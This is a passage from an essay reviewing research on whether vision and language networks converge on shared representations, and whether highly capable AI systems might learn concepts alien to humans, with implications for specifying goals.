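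Huh and colleagues compared a vision network with a language network using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten other pictures whose codes in the vision network were nearest to its own. They did the same for the captions in the language network, then counted how many of the ten appeared on both lists. The score is the average fraction shared, so 1 means the lists always agree, and chance gives about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision networks, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

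*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the score depends heavily on the size of the collection. With 1,024 items, both networks may pick the same poor match because the collection has nothing closer. With millions, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language network finds a caption about the same model of car. For one pair of networks, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision networks, or of language networks, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections.

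When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the agreement between pictures and text stayed stable. They conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased the agreement, but the gain stopped at 100 to 250 words. The networks do share at least some fine detail, however. On photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, vision and language networks reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision networks on the overall ranking of distances, but 77–85% on rankings within a single class.

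Other critics have questioned how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large networks can score as similar just because they are large. They corrected for this using the scores the networks would get if items were paired at random. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction mostly removed the growth of similarity with size for measures of overall structure, but not for measures that compare lists of neighbours. Larger networks agreed more on which items are close together, but not on how close. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is a coarse test, so the remaining agreement is about broad categories. Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that such conflicts arise because the measures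 test different criteria within one ordered family.

Researchers also disagree about whether language models still become more like vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia captions and found that agreement with vision models levelled off among recent ones when they ranked the language models by reasoning tests. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026) found that agreement keeps rising if the captions are clean and informative, so poor captions may explain part of the levelling off. But Herbst and colleagues agree that networks trained on different kinds of data remain much less alike than networks trained on the same kind.

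This matters for goals because a model with a low score may still have the concept. Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, in which networks could work alike even when their internal codes didn't match. A high score doesn't prove that the concept is the right one, since two learners could agree perfectly and both count staples as paperclips. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to determine what a code represents.

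Nearly all of this evidence concerns pictures and text. For a planner, it matters most whether models that predict the effects of actions also converge, but according to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers had hardly begun to study this.

### Where concepts may become alien

Del Rivo, in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, gives three reasons why a very capable system might think in concepts that people don't recognise. There may be many good ways to divide up the world, and people may use one shaped by their needs and brains. Other concepts may work better, especially for hard scientific problems. The world may also be very different from how people describe it, in which case a system's concepts would move away from human ones as its model improved.

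However, a system with limited computing resources has reason to keep a description that requires less computation. Predicting the path of a cannonball, for example, doesn't require quantum mechanics. Del Rivo expects computing limits to matter less as systems become more powerful, though the right new concept can also reduce the computation needed to solve a problem.

He expects some concepts to change more than others. There may be no better way to recognize dogs or tables than by the features people use, so once a system can do this reliably, he thinks further progress is unlikely to make those concepts stranger. People still have the ancient Greeks' concept of a dog, even though they have replaced most of Greek physics. He thinks new concepts are very likely in physics and mathematics. He also expects a capable system to invent concepts for its own activities, much as people invented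 the pawn when they invented chess. A learner with no interest in the game wouldn't arrive at the idea of a pawn just by looking at carved wood.

The convergence results fit this division fairly well. Networks trained in very different ways agree on broad categories of common things, and a paperclip that appears clearly in many pictures comes close to meeting the conditions for a natural latent. If someone wants an ordinary paperclip in cell five, there is good reason to expect that an improved model will still contain something that matches, and that a few labelled examples will be enough to find it.

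The expectation is weaker for things that leave few traces. For example, someone may care whether a colleague agreed to a plan freely or out of fear. The only evidence may be a single conversation, so the concept fails the redundancy condition. A learner could predict almost everything else about the office without it. A video model is therefore unlikely to learn the concept. A language model is much more likely to, because people often write about fear and consent, and it can learn from their descriptions without observing many cases.

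But text mostly describes cases that people have already encountered and judged. A more capable system could create new ones, such as a person who accepts a plan because the system recommended it but can't follow the reasons. Whether that person has consented is a question like the one about carbon-14. Two learners could have all the same observations and still need someone to decide the answer.
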